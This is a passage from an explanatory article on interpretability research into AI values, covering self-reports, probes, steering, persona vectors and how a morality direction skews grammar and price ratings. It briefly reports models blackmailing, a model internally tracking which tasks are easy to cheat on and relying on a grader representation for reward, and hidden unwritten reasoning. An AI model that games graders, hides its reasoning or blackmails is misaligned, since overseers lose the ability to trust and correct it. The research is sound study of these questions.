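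Training a model on documents about itself creates another problem for self-reports. Some of the documents in these experiments described Claude's tendencies or preferences. A model that later reports the same preference may be describing its own tendencies or recalling what it read about Claude, much as someone might call themselves stubborn because their family always has. Kutasov and colleagues found that models which recalled the constitution better also blackmailed less, so the documents affected behavior as well as recall. To separate the two sources of self-reports, researchers could train a model on documents that describe it as cautious and on examples in which it takes risks, then ask it whether it is cautious or risk-taking.

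### Reading and changing internal activity

Researchers call the list of numbers that represents a token in one layer of the network an activation. They can treat it as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and look for directions in that space that correspond to concepts. A common method compares two sets of texts:

direction = average activation for good deeds − average activation for bad deeds

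Projecting a new sentence's activation onto this direction gives a score for how good the deed is, as far as the network represents it. This is a simple linear probe that, unlike the probes used to read the Othello board, doesn't require training a classifier. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the network, but the network may not use it.

Steering tests whether the direction affects what the model writes. Researchers add some multiple of the direction to the activations while the model is running, or take away the part of each activation that lies along it. Taking something away is called ablation:

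new activation = activation − k × (activation · u) × u

Here u is the direction scaled to length 1, and the dot product gives the activation's score along u. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, (3, 4), and u is (1, 0). Setting k = 1 gives (0, 4), removing the information along u. Setting k = 2 gives (−3, 4), reversing the sign of the score.

If adding a cruelty direction makes a model's advice cruel, the direction can influence advice, but it may play no part in the advice the model normally gives. Researchers can test for a normal role by removing a direction. If removing a direction for independence stops the model from recommending boundaries, the direction probably contributes to those recommendations. Some internal patterns have little effect when researchers adjust them. An article in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a pattern's connections to later parts of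 the network predict whether it will steer behaviour.

The internal evidence matters more as models write down less of their thinking. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Højmark and colleagues describe Anthropic's tests of Claude Fable 5, in which probes showed that the model distinguished tasks that were easy to cheat on from those that were not, and did so more clearly as training went on. When Anthropic steered the model away from its representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward, which showed that the representation was influencing what it did.

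### Directions for whole characters

In 2025, Runjin Chen and others also found directions for character traits, which they called "persona vectors". For a trait such as malice, flattery or making things up, they prompted a model to show the trait and to avoid it, then took the difference between the average activations of the two sets of answers. Steering the model along this vector made it show more or less of the trait. When they fine-tuned models on flawed data, the shift in a model's activations along a vector was closely related to how much of the trait then appeared in its text. A single direction can therefore help explain why training on one kind of text changes behaviour elsewhere.

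The vector for malice is also present in a model that behaves well. Versions extracted early in pre-training, before there was an assistant that could be committed to anything, still work in the finished assistant. Characters seem to differ in how far the activations lie along such vectors, and in which circumstances.

The assistant axis that Lu and colleagues found describes the speaker more generally. Steering models away from the assistant end made them more willing to claim another identity, and strong steering often produced a mystical or theatrical style. Keeping the activations within their usual range made models more stable with emotionally vulnerable users and harder to lure into harmful roles. This is good evidence that the default character has a physical basis in the network, and that researchers can strengthen or weaken it without changing the prompt. But the axis doesn't identify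 the assistant's particular values. Two companies could train assistants that sit at the same point on it, even if one tells the daughter to set boundaries and the other tells her to be patient.

### When bad deeds spoil the grammar

A direction can also mix values that people judge separately. Cho and colleagues wrote sentences about 17 deeds, from very immoral to very moral, each in four versions with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. People's ratings of morality and grammar were practically unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05, compared with 0.46 for Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model. The model gave a grammatical sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop −3.77 on a scale from −10 to 10, and a sentence about spending retirement savings on clean water 9.29.

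The morality of a story did not affect closed models' grammar ratings, but it did affect some of these models' price estimates. Cho and colleagues put a watch, a clock or another object into the same 17 stories and asked what it was worth. GPT-5.4 Nano's estimates correlated at about 0.6 with the retail price, but also at 0.46 with people's ratings of how moral the deed was, which should have made no difference. Conversely, bad grammar and cheap objects had little influence on moral ratings.

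To see why, the researchers extracted directions for morality, grammar and price from other texts, using 48 good and 48 bad deeds for morality. In one layer of Qwen2.5 7B, the sentences' positions along the morality and grammar directions correlated at 0.75. The correlation between morality and price was 0.37 in an early layer and −0.80 in a middle one. A researcher who looked at only one layer could have concluded that the model links goodness with high prices or with low ones, depending on the layer.

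Cho and colleagues then reversed the morality direction while the model was giving ratings. The correlation between its moral ratings and human ratings fell from 0.92 to 0.68. Its price ratings became more accurate, with their correlation rising from 0.20 to as much as 0.55, and its grammar ratings improved too. Ratings of things unrelated to value, such as the size of animals, did not change. The morality direction therefore affects judgments of price and grammar. Cho and colleagues infer, probably correctly, that moral information normally interferes with these judgments. However, removing the direction had not worked reliably, so it is less certain how the model would rate the objects without any moral information.

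The same overlap appeared in versions of the models without post-training, so it can't come entirely from post-training. The overlap also makes it harder to find a value by looking for its direction. A direction that seems to represent respect for independence may partly represent goodness in general, or whatever people tend to praise. Steering along it could change many behaviours at once even if the model has no separate concern for independence.

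### From a concept to a commitment

Cho and colleagues suggest that if a model values honesty, honest statements should score highly on its morality direction. That is reasonable, but we would expect the same of a model that, like a con artist, knows people consider honesty good but doesn't value it.

A model must represent cruelty to write a convincing villain. A probe would detect cruelty in the activations while the model writes the villain's lines, and removing the corresponding direction would probably make the villain milder. The representation affects the text, but the model isn't committed to cruelty, because it uses the same representation to recognise cruelty in a user's message, refuse a cruel request and write the hero's reply. It could likewise use its representation of independence in a story about a rebellious daughter, a summary of a court case and a reply to a user who is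 tired of her mother's calls.

Evidence that a model is committed to a value would have to come from how the representation affects its behavior when the prompt leaves the choice to the model. Researchers could extract a direction for independence from one set of texts and suppress it while the default assistant performs other tasks, such as giving advice, handling a user's messages and choosing between changes to its own training. If the assistant then stopped protecting people's choices in all of these tasks, but its grammar, general kindness and ability to explain independence stayed the same, the direction would be functioning much as a value is supposed to.

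Researchers could then suppress the model's representation of the grader instead. If the assistant also stopped protecting people's choices under this change, its concern for independence would seem to depend on expecting approval. If it kept protecting them, reward-seeking would be a much less likely explanation.
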